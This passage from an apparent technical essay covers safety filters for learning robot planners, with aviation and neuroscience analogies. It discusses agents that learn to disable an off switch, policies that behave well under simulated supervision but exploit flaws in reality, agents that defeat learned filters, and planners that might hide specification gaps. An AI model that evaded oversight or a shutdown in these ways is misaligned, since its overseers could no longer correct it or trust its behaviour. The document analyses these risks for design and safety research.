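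Empirical Sarsa accounts for the coming abort when choosing where to work, so it stays in the simulation, where nobody intervenes. Evolution strategies needed far more training data but found the policy with the highest return. This policy behaves well when the supervisor simulates it, but in reality it exploits the flaw.

Langlois and Everitt argue that the low-scoring agents may be preferable, because the supervisor catches them repeatedly and learns that the reward is flawed. That is a good argument during development, but in a working hospital, a planner that keeps sending commands its filter must block will deliver few trays, and its safety depends entirely on the filter.

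In a further test, an agent picks among three options worth 1, 0 and −1, and the modification favours whichever options the agent's policy makes least likely. Evolution strategies learned to give the worst option a probability of 65% and the best one 2%, so that the modification would usually select the best. Their expected reward was 0.55, while Q-learning kept favouring the best option and got −0.46. REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, learned a policy unlike any of the others and got −0.54. Langlois and Everitt did not explain its behaviour, and this gap matters for robotics because many robot policies are now trained with policy-gradient methods.

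### The off switch and the whisky

Ignoring modifications is not always desirable. In one grid world, a supervisor may permanently stop the agent on its way to a goal, unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. In another, a bottle of whisky lies on the direct route to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but random moves then replace 90% of the agent's choices.

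| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | yes | no |

Designers want "no" in both columns, but none of the algorithms achieves this. The ones that leave the off switch alone don't avoid damage to themselves. A hospital robot trained with one of them would accept being stopped, but it might also learn to take a route that wears out its brakes.

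Designers can get both answers by treating the two modifications differently. For the off switch, they record the action the agent executed, as before. For the whisky, they record the action the agent chose, so the random moves appear to be part of the environment and Q-learning learns to avoid the bottle. This only works if the modification depends on the agent's choice in the present state, so it can't work for a supervisor who examines what the policy would do in other states.

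### Learning through a perfect filter

Oh and colleagues record the proposed action throughout and treat the filter as part of the world. If the planner proposes $a$ and the filter $\phi$ turns it into $\phi(s,a)$, the planner experiences

$P_\phi(s' \mid s,a) = P(s' \mid s, \phi(s,a)), \qquad r_\phi(s,a) = r(s, \phi(s,a))$

Here $P$ gives the probability of each next state and $r$ the reward. Even Q-learning responds to a filter in this arrangement, because every estimate now includes what the filter does. That seems to invite the behaviour that Langlois and Everitt warn about, but the theorem shows that nothing is lost if the filter is perfect, meaning that it passes every safe action and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one. From any recoverable starting state,

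$\sup_{\pi} V_\phi^{\pi}(s) = \sup_{\pi\ \text{safe}} V^{\pi}(s)$

The left side is the highest value any policy can approach with the filter in place. The right side is the highest value that policies that never take an unsafe action can approach without the filter.

A safe policy behaves the same with or without the filter, because the filter passes all its actions. The best policy with the filter therefore does at least as well as the best safe policy without it. It can't do better, because the filter lets only safe actions through, so some safe policy could have produced the same behaviour. As long as the filter never changes, the filtered world is an ordinary MDP, so an algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs converges here too. The same filter must stay in place after training.

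In one of Oh and colleagues' tests, a simulated car earned reward for circling quickly inside a square wall. With a filter that simulated an emergency stop before passing each command, the car learned faster than with standard training and ended with a higher return. They attribute this to the filter preventing many useless crashes, since the reward pushed the car towards the wall. When the task was to drive to a goal, the filter had fewer dangerous attempts to prevent, and the final returns with and without it were nearly the same.

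Evolution strategies found a harmful policy in the simulation problem because the supervisor was not a perfect filter. It allowed the agent to exploit the flaw in reality as long as it behaved well in simulation. A perfect filter would block the exploit in both simulation and reality, whatever the policy did elsewhere. The best remaining return would be 1.8, and evolution strategies would have to learn honest completion to get it.

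A planner's awareness of its filter is therefore harmless if the filter is perfect, at least for the harms that the filter covers.

### Optimising through a flawed filter

If the filter is flawed, training pushes the planner to exploit any flaw that increases reward. Langlois and Everitt cite a 2018 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter on its actions.

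A filter can also fail without anything like a search for its weaknesses. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, studied filters that predict the next state with a learned model and add a margin for the model's error. They set the margin to cover 95% of errors, and it did so for the policy that had collected the data. For policies trained with reinforcement learning, coverage fell as low as 3% on simulated four-rotor drones. Coverage was lowest for the policies whose actions differed most from those in the data.

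The cause was how the team had collected the data. Only about 3% of the variation in the original policy's commands was independent of the state, so the model could not separate the effect of a command from the effect of the state. For one of the four motors, it got the direction of the effect wrong. When the team added much more random variation while collecting data, median coverage on the quadrotors rose to between 88% and 96%. Enlarging the margin instead worked poorly, because the margins had to grow by a factor of 5 to 13 and used up much of the motors' ability to correct the flight.

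How much such errors matter depends on the reward. In two simulated running tasks with a speed limit, Walker and HalfCheetah, the reward favours speed. The trained policies spent 69% and 99% of their steps, respectively, so close to the limit that a model error could push them over it. With a fixed margin, they broke the limit on 31.9% and 72.3% of steps. A margin that adjusted itself during training cut these rates to 2.4% and 0.0%. On the quadrotors, at most 3% of steps came that close to a limit, so the remaining errors did little harm. Engineers should therefore check a filter most carefully where breaking its rule would increase the reward.

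### Action aliasing

Even a correct filter can make learning harder. Suppose a filter limits the hospital robot to 0.5 metres per second beside a bed. Requests for 0.6, 1 and 2 metres per second all produce the same speed and the same reward. If the planner currently requests 2, a small change in its request doesn't change the reward, so the reward gives no information about whether to raise or lower the request.

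Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. They study filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. All the unsafe actions that lie straight out from one point on the boundary of the safe set end up at that point. If $u^b$ is the boundary point and $u^e$ is any of those unsafe actions, then

$Q(s, u^e) = Q(s, u^b)$

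and the slope of $Q$ in that direction is zero. Algorithms that improve a policy by following the slope can't make progress there.

Engineers can also build the filter into the policy and calculate how each change in the proposed action alters the executed one. The problem then appears in the filter's Jacobian, which loses rank because changes straight towards or away from the boundary have no effect. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the optimal value is the same whether the filter is in the policy or the environment, but in their experiments aliasing did more harm when it was in the policy. With the filter in the environment, an imperfect estimate of $Q$ may still have a slight slope, which can help by chance.

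Kushwaha and Biron found that aliasing can stop learning altogether even with the filter in the environment. On CartPole, a standard task in which a moving cart balances a pole, 4 of 10 runs never learned. Their returns stayed between 8 and 32, compared with about 136 for the others. In one stalled run, the filter mapped 55% of the action range to a single action. The estimated value varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range in that run, compared with 1.14 in a healthy run.

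The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

$r' = r - w\,\lVert u - \phi(s,u) \rVert^2$

With $w = 1$, a request for 2 metres per second beside the bed now incurs a penalty of 2.25 and a request for 1 incurs 0.25, so training pushes the request down towards 0.5. With $w = 0.3$ and each correction measured relative to the action range, all four stalled CartPole runs recovered. With $w = 1$, one recovered only partially. The penalty also made the quadrotor policies less dependent on the filter. When the team switched the filter off, an average of at most 2.1% of episodes were unsafe on any task.

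The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* instead recommends learning values only for executed actions, so that no outcome is credited to an action that never happened. This reasoning is sound, but the planner still has to choose among proposals, and its value estimates are unreliable for proposals that the filter always replaces. In Kushwaha and Biron's tests, 1 of 10 runs with this method stalled even though they kept the penalty.

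If the filter is perfect, penalizing the planner for corrections does not lower the best achievable reward, because the planner can avoid the penalty by proposing the command the filter would have chosen. But an unsafe command that a flawed filter misses also incurs no penalty, so penalizing corrections may shift the planner from violations that the filter catches to violations that it doesn't.

### Training policies to cooperate with their filters

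If engineers train a policy without a filter and add one later, the two can push the robot in opposite directions. In *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026) had a Unitree G1 humanoid reach towards a spot that a basketball partly blocked. The learning component was a tracker, a skill that turns a planned movement into joint commands, and the filter checked its output. The tracker kept moving the hand forward while the filter kept pushing it back, and the robot shook violently. Operators had to stop 5 of 10 trials.

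The team then trained two trackers, TWIST2 and SONIC, with the filter switched on. Their full method, CoFiT, also gives the tracker the distance to the nearest constraint, the changes in the command that would move the robot away from it, and a short history of the filter's corrections. It penalises commands that need correcting. The table shows the share of time that each tracker broke a constraint in simulation, always with the filter active.

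| How the team trained the tracker | TWIST2 | SONIC |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 23.8% | 20.5% |
| With the filter | 19.3% | 14.2% |
| With the filter and penalties | 15.5% | 13.4% |
| With the filter and constraint information | 5.0% | 12.4% |
| CoFiT | 1.7% | 11.3% |

On the real robot, operators stopped none of the 10 trials with the CoFiT version of TWIST2. SONIC needed no stops with or without CoFiT, but CoFiT raised SONIC's average position error from 5.5 to 12.2 centimetres. The gains are therefore large for TWIST2 and modest for SONIC.

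These results seem to contradict Oh and colleagues, whose planner needs no information about the filter. The difference probably lies in what the policies can observe. The theorem assumes a policy that can respond to the full state, but the trackers had no information about the obstacles. If the ball is just left of the hand's path in one scene and just right of it in another, a tracker that receives identical inputs can't adjust its movement to the ball's position. The filter was also imperfect because it relaxed its constraints when it found no command that satisfied them all. A tracker could then push harder into a constraint without receiving a larger correction, so Mohnot and colleagues added a separate penalty for the relaxation.

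Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, trained policies inside a filter without giving them information about it or penalising corrections. Two simulated four-legged robots each tried to reach the other's end of a small field, and a robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The policies trained inside the filter won 76.5% of their games and avoided safety violations in 90.0% of them.

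The team also added the same filter to four kinds of policy that had trained without it. This raised the share of safe games by up to 22.4 percentage points but changed win rates by at most 7.4 points. In a second game, with one attacker and one defender, the filter cut the win rate of the best such policy from 68.1% to 46.0% without making it safer. A filter added only after training can reduce performance a lot, and an operator who sees that loss may be tempted to switch the filter off.

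Wu and colleagues prove that perfect filters leave a robot with no weakness that a safe opponent could exploit. But their learned filter allowed violations in a tenth of games, and they leave open what can be proved for imperfect filters.

### Freezing the lower layer or training both

Wu and colleagues first trained their filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail, then froze it while the task policies learned. This order suits a worst-case guarantee because the filter's training does not rely on a particular planner behaving well. A frozen skill or filter also keeps its certificate when the planner changes. But its mistakes also remain, and the planner can encounter them throughout its training.

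The reverse order, in which the filter is trained after the policy, takes less training time in some cases. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) froze policies that turn objects in a robot hand and then trained a filter for them. Training the filter took about 4 hours, whereas retraining a policy to drop things less often would have taken 28 to 30 hours for most objects. Random noise altered the policy's commands during training so that the filter would encounter a wider range of them. Even so, engineers would need to test the filter again before pairing it with a new planner.

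Training both layers together gives the filter data from the situations the planner actually reaches, but the filter starts out untrained. *RECREG* (2026) trains a task policy and a backup policy at the same time, and notes that its shield can wrongly allow unsafe actions early in learning. That may be acceptable in simulation but not in a hospital ward. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) retrains the filter and the policy in turn, and penalises the policy for departing from the filtered action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) also alternates between updating its safety estimates and its policy, and pulls the policy's proposed actions towards the filtered ones.

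*FAITH* gives the filter and the planner separate objectives, which keeps the filter from learning to permit whatever earns task reward. The filter learns only to prevent harm with small corrections. The planner learns only to earn task reward through the filter, which stays fixed during each planner update. On a simulated humanoid that had to walk while staying clear of a protected region, this gave a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the unfiltered return.

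Even with separate objectives, the filter still depends on the planner, whose behaviour determines much of the data the filter learns from. *FAITH* therefore keeps old examples of dangerous situations so that the filter doesn't forget them if the planner stops visiting them. The self-adjusting margin that Kushwaha and Biron used has a similar weakness. It shrinks a little after every step whose error it covered, so a planner could in principle shrink it by staying in easy situations before entering a hard one.

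Kushwaha and Biron stop the adjustment at the end of training, freeze the policy and the filter, and test the pair on fresh episodes. If at most 8 of 300 episodes are unsafe, they can state with 95% confidence that the true rate of unsafe episodes is no higher than 5%. They certified 68 of 80 policies this way, and in 200 further episodes none of the 68 exceeded that rate. The certificate requires no assumption about the filter's model, but it applies only to that policy with that filter under the same starting conditions, and any further training voids it.

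Freezing a controller's code is also not enough if the planner can set values inside it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025) placed a learning planner above a conventional controller that makes a simulated car drift around bends. The planner chooses how sharply the car should turn, and a filter corrects that choice. The planner also chooses, within a fixed range, the road friction value that the controller uses in its calculations, and the filter does not correct this value. Training rewards the planner for keeping the car on its path, not for estimating friction correctly, so it may learn a false value that cancels some other error in the controller's model. A certificate for the controller would have to cover every friction value in that range.

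## What forbidding bypass costs: aircraft flight limits and the vertebrate motor system

A planner that can't bypass its lower layer can't correct that layer's mistakes. Two layered systems that predate learning robots give an idea of how much this matters. In many airliners, pilots fly through computers that limit what the aircraft may do. In mammals, the cerebral cortex, which learns throughout life, moves the body mostly through older circuits in the brainstem and spinal cord, but in many primates it also has a path that bypasses them.

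### Limits that a pilot cannot normally exceed

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. On Airbus aircraft, these computers also provide flight-envelope protection, which keeps the aircraft within set limits. The pilot still chooses and adjusts manoeuvres but normally can't exceed those limits.

One limit applies to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Germany's air accident investigator, the BFU (2015), describes the protection on the Airbus A321. With the autopilot off, the protection starts when the measured angle reaches a threshold, $\alpha_{\text{prot}}$. The pilot then uses the sidestick to request an angle of attack. If the pilot releases the stick, the computers bring the angle towards $\alpha_{\text{prot}}$.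 Pulling the stick all the way back requests a slightly larger angle, $\alpha_{\max}$, which is the most the pilot can request.

According to Airbus' *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023), aircraft generations with such protection have 89% fewer accidents from loss of control in flight. Newer aircraft also differ from older ones in other ways, so the protection may not account for the whole drop. Airbus adds that the protection stays available after any single system failure, but it can still do the wrong thing while available.

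### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending false readings. Two minutes later, the flight control computers pushed the nose down. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the cause to the way the computers handled brief errors.

The computers normally averaged the angles of attack from units 1 and 2. If either reading differed too much from the other two, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for almost every pattern of errors, but it failed when one unit produced several false spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests all missed the flaw when Airbus developed the system in the early 1990s.

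The captain pulled back on the stick immediately. The ATSB found from the flight recorder that the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds and fell 150 feet in that time. It then responded normally, and he recovered after losing 690 feet in all. Less than three minutes later, it pitched down again and did not respond to the stick for at least two seconds. The flight control system then switched to a mode called alternate law, which has fewer protections, and the captain flew by hand to the nearest suitable airport. Many people had been thrown against the ceiling, and at least 119 of the 315 on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

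Airbus redesigned the algorithm. The flaw had caused a pitch-down only once in more than 28 million flight hours, rare enough to meet the certification rules for an effect of that severity. But the captain had information that could have prevented the plunge. His display was fluctuating while the first officer's display and the standby instruments were steady. He had therefore already stopped trusting the faulty unit, but he had no quick way to make the flight control computers stop using it.

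### Lufthansa flight 1829

Six years later, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on an Airbus A321 froze during a climb out of Bilbao. They kept reporting about 4.5 degrees. At first this was harmless, but $\alpha_{\text{prot}}$ falls as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound. By the time the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, $\alpha_{\text{prot}}$ had fallen to 4.2 degrees, below the frozen reading, and the protection started to lower the nose.

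On a working aircraft, lowering the nose would have reduced the measured angle until it reached the target. Here the measured angle could not change, so the computers kept pushing the nose down. The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The captain took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet.

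Pulling the stick fully back worked because it requested $\alpha_{\max}$, which was 5.8 degrees when the autopilot disconnected, above the frozen reading of 4.5 degrees. But $\alpha_{\max}$ falls as speed rises. If it had dropped below 4.5 degrees, even a full pull would have requested a smaller angle than the sensors reported, and the nose would have kept going down. *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0135R3* (2018), from Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, confirms that in the worst case a pilot could not stop the descent with the stick.

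The computers compared the three sensors and rejected the one that disagreed. This is the usual defence against a bad sensor, but here it made things worse because the rejected sensor was the only one still working. The captain had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level. The aircraft had automatically sent all three readings to the airline's technicians, who eventually suggested that sensors 1 and 2 had frozen and that switching off one more air data unit might be enough to stop the protection. About 55 minutes after the trouble began, the crew switched off unit 2. With two of its three units now unavailable, the flight control system changed to alternate law, and the protection stopped. The aircraft landed safely, and nobody was hurt.

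Pilots soon received an emergency procedure for this situation, which was to switch off two of the three air data units. EASA later required airlines to replace the sensors most likely to freeze. More than four years after the incident, *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2019), a rule from the FAA, the US regulator, required new flight control software that was better at detecting blocked sensors. It gave airlines up to 36 months to update the A320, at a cost of at most $8,225 per aircraft.

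### A fault in the computer itself

A lower layer can also fail when its sensors work. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 cruising in smooth air pitched down with the autopilot on and lost about 100 feet. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent database of US accident records, lists 22 minor injuries. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, from France's investigation bureau (BEA), reports that the movement lasted four to five seconds and probably happened as control passed from one flight computer to another.

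Airbus identified a possible fault in one version of that computer. In November 2025, regulators ordered airlines to replace that version before the next passenger flight. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) keeps that order in force and warns that, in the worst case, an unwanted movement of the tail surfaces could overload the aircraft's structure. The replacement that EASA first required had a lower version number than the faulty one. Engineers should therefore keep an older version of a lower layer ready in case an update is worse.

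### Limits that a pilot can override

Boeing designed the 777 so that pilots can exceed its flight limits by pulling or turning the controls hard enough. As the aircraft approaches a limit, warnings sound and the controls become harder to move. In an example from Aviation Today (1999), a 777 pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull more than 2.5 g, or 2.5 times the normal force of gravity. Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who worked for the pilots' union, argued that a load above 3.8 g may damage the aircraft, but less than hitting the ground would.

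A good argument for the Airbus approach is that a pilot in an emergency can pull the stick all the way back without having to judge how hard is too hard. Airbus's limits protect the aircraft from pilot error, while Boeing's let the pilot override the computer when it is wrong.

Overridable limits would probably have helped on the Lufthansa flight, because the co-pilot could have overridden the protection within seconds. They would have helped less on the Qantas flight, where the false command lasted less than two seconds. Even when an override exists, a pilot may not be able to use it in time. On Boeing's 737 MAX, one faulty angle-of-attack sensor could cause a system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Pilots could disable MCAS with two switches, but Boeing had left it out of the flight manual, and its effects were hard to recognise among many other warnings. Two of the aircraft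 crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. The crew in the second crash did use the switches, but then couldn't turn the manual trim wheel against the forces on the tail.

### What a direct path adds to the hand

Muscles contract when motor neurons in the spinal cord or brainstem signal them. Most of the cortex's commands reach these neurons through intermediate circuits, which also handle posture, walking and reflexes. In macaques, apes and humans, some cortical cells also connect directly to motor neurons, including many that control the hand. If the intermediate circuits are compared to a robot's certified skills, these direct connections are a way to bypass them.

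For *The Functional Organization of the Motor System in the Monkey*, Lawrence and Kuypers (1968) cut the pyramidal tracts, the bundles of fibres that run directly from the cortex to the spinal cord, on both sides of the brainstem in rhesus monkeys. The animals recovered well enough to sit, run and climb, but they never regained independent finger movements. To take food from a small hole, they had to close the whole hand. Some then found it hard to let go of the food, although they easily released the cage bars while climbing. The muscles that open the hand still worked during climbing, which suggests that the remaining pathways could open the hand as part of that movement but not as a separate act.

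In a second set of experiments, they also cut some of the pathways that start in the brainstem. Monkeys that lost the inner group of these pathways had great difficulty sitting up, turning and walking, but could still use their hands if something supported their bodies. Those that lost the outer group could walk and climb, but had trouble using the hand separately from the rest of the arm. So the brainstem provides posture and whole-limb movements, and the cortical route adds fine control of the fingers.

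These lesions can't show how much of the loss came from the direct connections, because the pyramidal tracts also carry many fibres that end on intermediate circuits. Comparisons between species suggest that the direct connections contribute to dexterity. Bortoff and Strick (1993) found that capuchin monkeys, which pick up small objects between finger and thumb and use tools, have many cortical fibres ending among the motor neurons for the hand, while squirrel monkeys, which do neither, have few. Gu and colleagues (2017) found that young mice have some direct connections but lose them as they mature. Mice with a mutation that preserved the connections handled food more skilfully than normal adults.

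Other evidence suggests that a good intermediate layer can do much of what direct connections do. In 2004, Sasaki, Isa and colleagues cut the cortical route in macaques below a group of relay cells in the neck but above the motor neurons for the hand. This removed the direct connections but left the relay cells in place. Within weeks the monkeys could again grip between finger and thumb, though some of their hand movements remained impaired.

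A planner that cannot bypass its low-level skills can still keep some of the dexterity that direct control provides. How much it keeps depends on how finely it can command those skills. For a robot hand, engineers could add a skill that moves each finger separately and limits its force. But finer commands also give the planner more ways to produce untested behaviour, as the experiments on steering learned controllers showed, so the added skill needs its own certificate.

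### Holding one's breath

In breathing, the two layers can issue conflicting commands. Circuits in the brainstem keep a person breathing during sleep, and the cortex can interrupt them so that the person can speak, swim or hold their breath. Some of the cortex's commands reach the breathing muscles without passing through the brainstem's rhythm generator. Some patients with damage to this cortical route can no longer take a deep breath on request but still breathe automatically.

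When people hold their breath, carbon dioxide builds up in the blood and the urge to breathe grows. The diaphragm begins to contract involuntarily, and most people give in after a minute or so. The brainstem therefore lets people start holding their breath but makes it more and more unpleasant to continue, and the automatic rhythm returns if they lose consciousness.

The urge to breathe depends on more than blood chemistry. In 1954, Ward Fowler let volunteers who could hold their breath no longer take a few breaths of a gas that did not improve their oxygen or carbon dioxide levels. They could then hold their breath again for a while. Some of the relief seems to come from the movement of breathing, so a person can partly satisfy the brainstem's check without improving the blood oxygen and carbon dioxide levels it exists to protect.

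Swimmers can defeat it more dangerously. Breathing fast and deeply before a dive removes carbon dioxide from the blood but stores little extra oxygen. The urge to breathe then comes too late, and some swimmers lose consciousness under water and inhale water when automatic breathing resumes. The learned plan has changed what the lower layer senses, as the hospital robot did when it drove into the curtains, and the lower layer's normal rule then produces a fatal response.

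### Shaping what the learner wants

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, makes this kind of influence central to his theory of the brain. His theory, explained in an essay in Asterisk, divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum, learns about the world and makes plans. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate. It produces some reflexes directly, but its larger role is to send the signals that train the learning subsystem. These signals make food and warmth feel good and embarrassment feel bad, and the learning subsystem comes to plan accordingly.

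The steering subsystem has no innate concept of a colleague or a scientist, so it isn't obvious how it could make someone ashamed of making a mistake in front of one. Byrnes proposes that parts of the learning subsystem, which he calls Thought Assessors, learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Over time, these predictions connect learned ideas to innate reactions. A baby laughs when tickled because it senses a little danger while basically safe, and an adult can laugh at a joke because a predictor has learned to recognise the same mix of danger and safety in a more abstract form.

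Some findings fit this account. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had stored many specific instructions there. In songbirds, dopamine cells signal whether a note came closer to the song the bird is trying to copy. But *Asterisk* describes the theory as far from validated in its details, and the evidence for complex innate signals doesn't show that Thought Assessors exist.

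Penalizing a robot's planner when a filter corrects it shapes the planner much as pain and reward shape a person's behavior. Training with these penalties can preserve more dexterity than a hard limit, because the planner keeps access to movements it rarely needs, but it gives no worst-case guarantee. People, for example, will put up with pain for something they value enough, and they find ways to enjoy a reward without the benefit it evolved for, such as eating calorie-free sweeteners.

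*Bridging Intelligence and Instinct* (Zhang and Lu, 2023) describes a control system for a mobile robot that is modeled on the brainstem but is much stricter. A language model, the "brain", sends high-level commands to an "instinct" layer, which checks every command and can reject any it classifies as unsafe. This layer also avoids obstacles and protects the motors from overload. Its modules run on their own chips with top priority, so they keep working if the language model fails.

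The brainstem does not check every command from the cortex, so in this respect the robot design is closer to an Airbus than to an animal. All sensor data in Zhang and Lu's robot also pass through the instinct layer, which sends the language model a simplified version. This saves computation, but a faulty instinct layer would mislead the planner as well. The Qantas captain noticed his bad data because he had other instruments to compare it with. Animals have some of this independence too, because the visual cortex and an innate visual centre in the midbrain each process what the eyes see, although damage to the eyes would affect both.

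### Who should hold the override

Neither system closely resembles a learning planner that uses tested low-level skills. Pilots have passed years of training and checks and face the same danger as their passengers, so designers can give them an override and expect them to use it well. Designers can't expect the same of a planner that may have learned to seek reward in ways that harm the hospital. Brains are an even looser comparison, because evolution favoured animals that left descendants, whether or not the movements their brainstems produced were safe for others nearby.

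Both drawbacks also apply to a planner that can act only through its skills. It loses any fine control the skills leave out, and it can't correct the skills when they are wrong. Engineers can reduce the loss of fine control by adding better skills. Correcting wrong skills requires somebody to have an override, and aircraft designs have examples of several places to put one.

| Who acts, and how | What happens on the aircraft | If a learning planner could do the same |
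|---|---|---|
| A pilot pushes harder on the controls (Boeing 777) | the aircraft exceeds the limit | it could exceed any limit whenever it chose |
| A pilot presses a guarded switch (some Embraer business jets) | the computers change to a simpler direct mode | it could remove the protection and keep control |
| A crew switches off two air data units (Airbus procedure) | the protection against a stall stops | it could disable its limits by disabling sensors |
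| The manufacturer replaces the software | the fault disappears for good, but sometimes years later | it could install any rule it liked |

AOPA's *A fly by wire future* describes the Embraer switch as a measure for electrical emergencies. A similar switch would also suit a robot if a person controls it and the planner cannot press it. The planner could still report that a filter seems wrong, for example because the filter detects an obstacle that two cameras don't. The report could summon a person but not change the limit.

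That person needs evidence that was not selected by the planner. The Lufthansa technicians automatically received the readings from all three sensors, so they could compare them without relying on the crew's description. A hospital operator should likewise get the raw sensor data, and preferably a view from a camera that the robot doesn't control.

The design in the third row of the table needs to change for the hospital robot. When an Airbus loses too many sensors, it gives the pilot more freedom, because flying without protections is safer than having them act on false readings. A robot that did this would reward its planner with more freedom for covering sensors. When the robot's sensors fail or disagree, a fallback controller should instead take over and, if stopping is safe there, stop the robot.

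Unlike an airliner in flight, a hospital robot can stop, and it can usually wait for an operator to look at the data. If the operator finds that the filter is wrong, the override could let the robot move only at speeds too low for a collision to do much harm, instead of removing every limit. A robot that has stopped in a doorway during an evacuation can't wait, so staff also need a handle that releases its brakes and lets them push it out of the way.

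## Whether a fixed interface can hold a far more capable planner

An operator who releases a stopped robot has to judge whether its planner can be trusted to continue. This gets harder as planners become more capable, so it would help if safety didn't depend on the planner at all. The argument that a fixed interface can achieve this has four premises:

- Every effect that the planner has on the world passes through the interface.
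- Engineers have certified everything that the planner can do through the interface.
- The certified behaviour excludes every harm that matters.
- The lower layer stays as the engineers certified it.

If all four conditions hold, the planner's ability and aims do not affect safety. A more capable planner chooses better among the command sequences that the interface accepts, but none of those sequences causes any of the harms that matter. For example, if a speed cap of 1 metre per second works, no planner can make the robot drive faster, however capable it is.

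The reasoning is valid, so anyone who objects to it has to show that a premise is false. If engineers are 95% sure of each premise and their doubts are independent, they can be only about 81% sure that all four are true. A capable planner is also more likely than a mediocre one to discover which premise is false.

### Hidden flaws, and cheaper proofs

A planner may be able to bypass the interface if it finds a flaw in its sandbox, or rewrite its skills if it finds a flaw in the update system. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two models with their cyber safeguards disabled had broken into a hardened test network without human help, using routes its builders had not planted. Engineers should therefore expect a far more capable planner to find flaws their reviews missed.

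A speed filter, however, contains far less code than a company network, and engineers can prove that a small program meets its specification. In a machine-checked proof, a program called a proof checker verifies every step. Such proofs have been rare because experts had to write them by hand, but AI is making them much easier to produce. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) worked with Iris, a logic for programs whose parts run simultaneously and share memory. They deleted the human-written proofs of 4,257 lemmas (smaller theorems that support larger ones) and had Claude Opus 4.7 write new ones without internet access. When the checker rejected a proof, the model received the error and the remaining goal, and could try again up to 30 times. It proved every lemma, 79% at the first attempt, in about 380 hours of model time. It also proved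 all 217 lemmas in a set about Rust's standard libraries.

This experiment was itself an example of an untrusted planner working through a checked interface. The team didn't have to trust the model because the surrounding software blocked edits that skipped a proof or assumed the result, and it accepted a lemma only after the checker had.

*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates what it might cost to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. Its roughly 10,000 lines of code involve 70,000 to 140,000 proof goals, which would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million at one proof agent's average price of $12.60 per problem. At the same rate per line, a filter of 1,800 lines, the size of AuthGuard-R's core, would cost about $160,000 to $320,000, which a manufacturer could spread over many robots.

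As proofs become easier to produce, it becomes more plausible that a small filter has no hidden flaws, but the proofs don't cover the whole system. A proof about a filter's code usually assumes that the processor runs the code correctly. It also can't stop an administrator from approving a bad update.

### Who writes the specification?

In Kan and colleagues' experiment, people had already written the statements that the model had to prove. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, studied what happens when a model has to write them too. They took 500 real software issues and gave each a formal specification, a precise statement of what the corrected code must do. About a quarter of Claude Opus 4.8's fixes that passed every ordinary test were still flawed. The model resolved 95.1% of the issues when given a correct specification and 85.0% without one. When it had to write its own specification,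 the advantage disappeared, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit.

Specifications usually failed because they covered only part of the required behaviour. For example, one task was to calculate the smallest box that encloses every point in a plot. A complete specification requires every point to lie inside the box and every side of the box to touch a point. Without the second requirement, a program that returned a box a thousand times too large would pass with a valid proof.

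An untrusted model can write the proofs, because the checker rejects bad ones. But it shouldn't make the final decision on the specification, because, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, no proof can establish that a formal specification matches what people meant. They had other models test each specification by looking for wrong programs that satisfied it. A capable planner could search for the same gaps and not report them.

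### Certifying more general skills

Certification also gets harder as skills become more general. The hospital robot's braking condition, $d \ge v^2/4$, covers infinitely many combinations of distance and speed. The message tool is much harder to certify, even though a 10,000-word vocabulary allows a finite number of 100-word strings ($10^{400}$), because nobody has a formula that separates harmful messages from harmless ones.

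Physical skills also get harder to test as they become more general. Engineers can test a skill that opens one type of door on just that type, but a skill that operates any handle also needs tests on ovens, gas valves and drug cabinets. A skill that carries out any spoken instruction needs a certificate for every instruction, which is the problem engineers hoped to avoid by dividing the work into skills. It would probably also need its own learned planner.

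Even the proofs in *SWE-Proof* covered only new or changed code, which in the original fixes averaged two functions and 14 lines. The proofs relied on assumptions about the other functions that this code calls. The team tested those assumptions on many inputs but did not prove them.

### Limiting how long an agent may act alone

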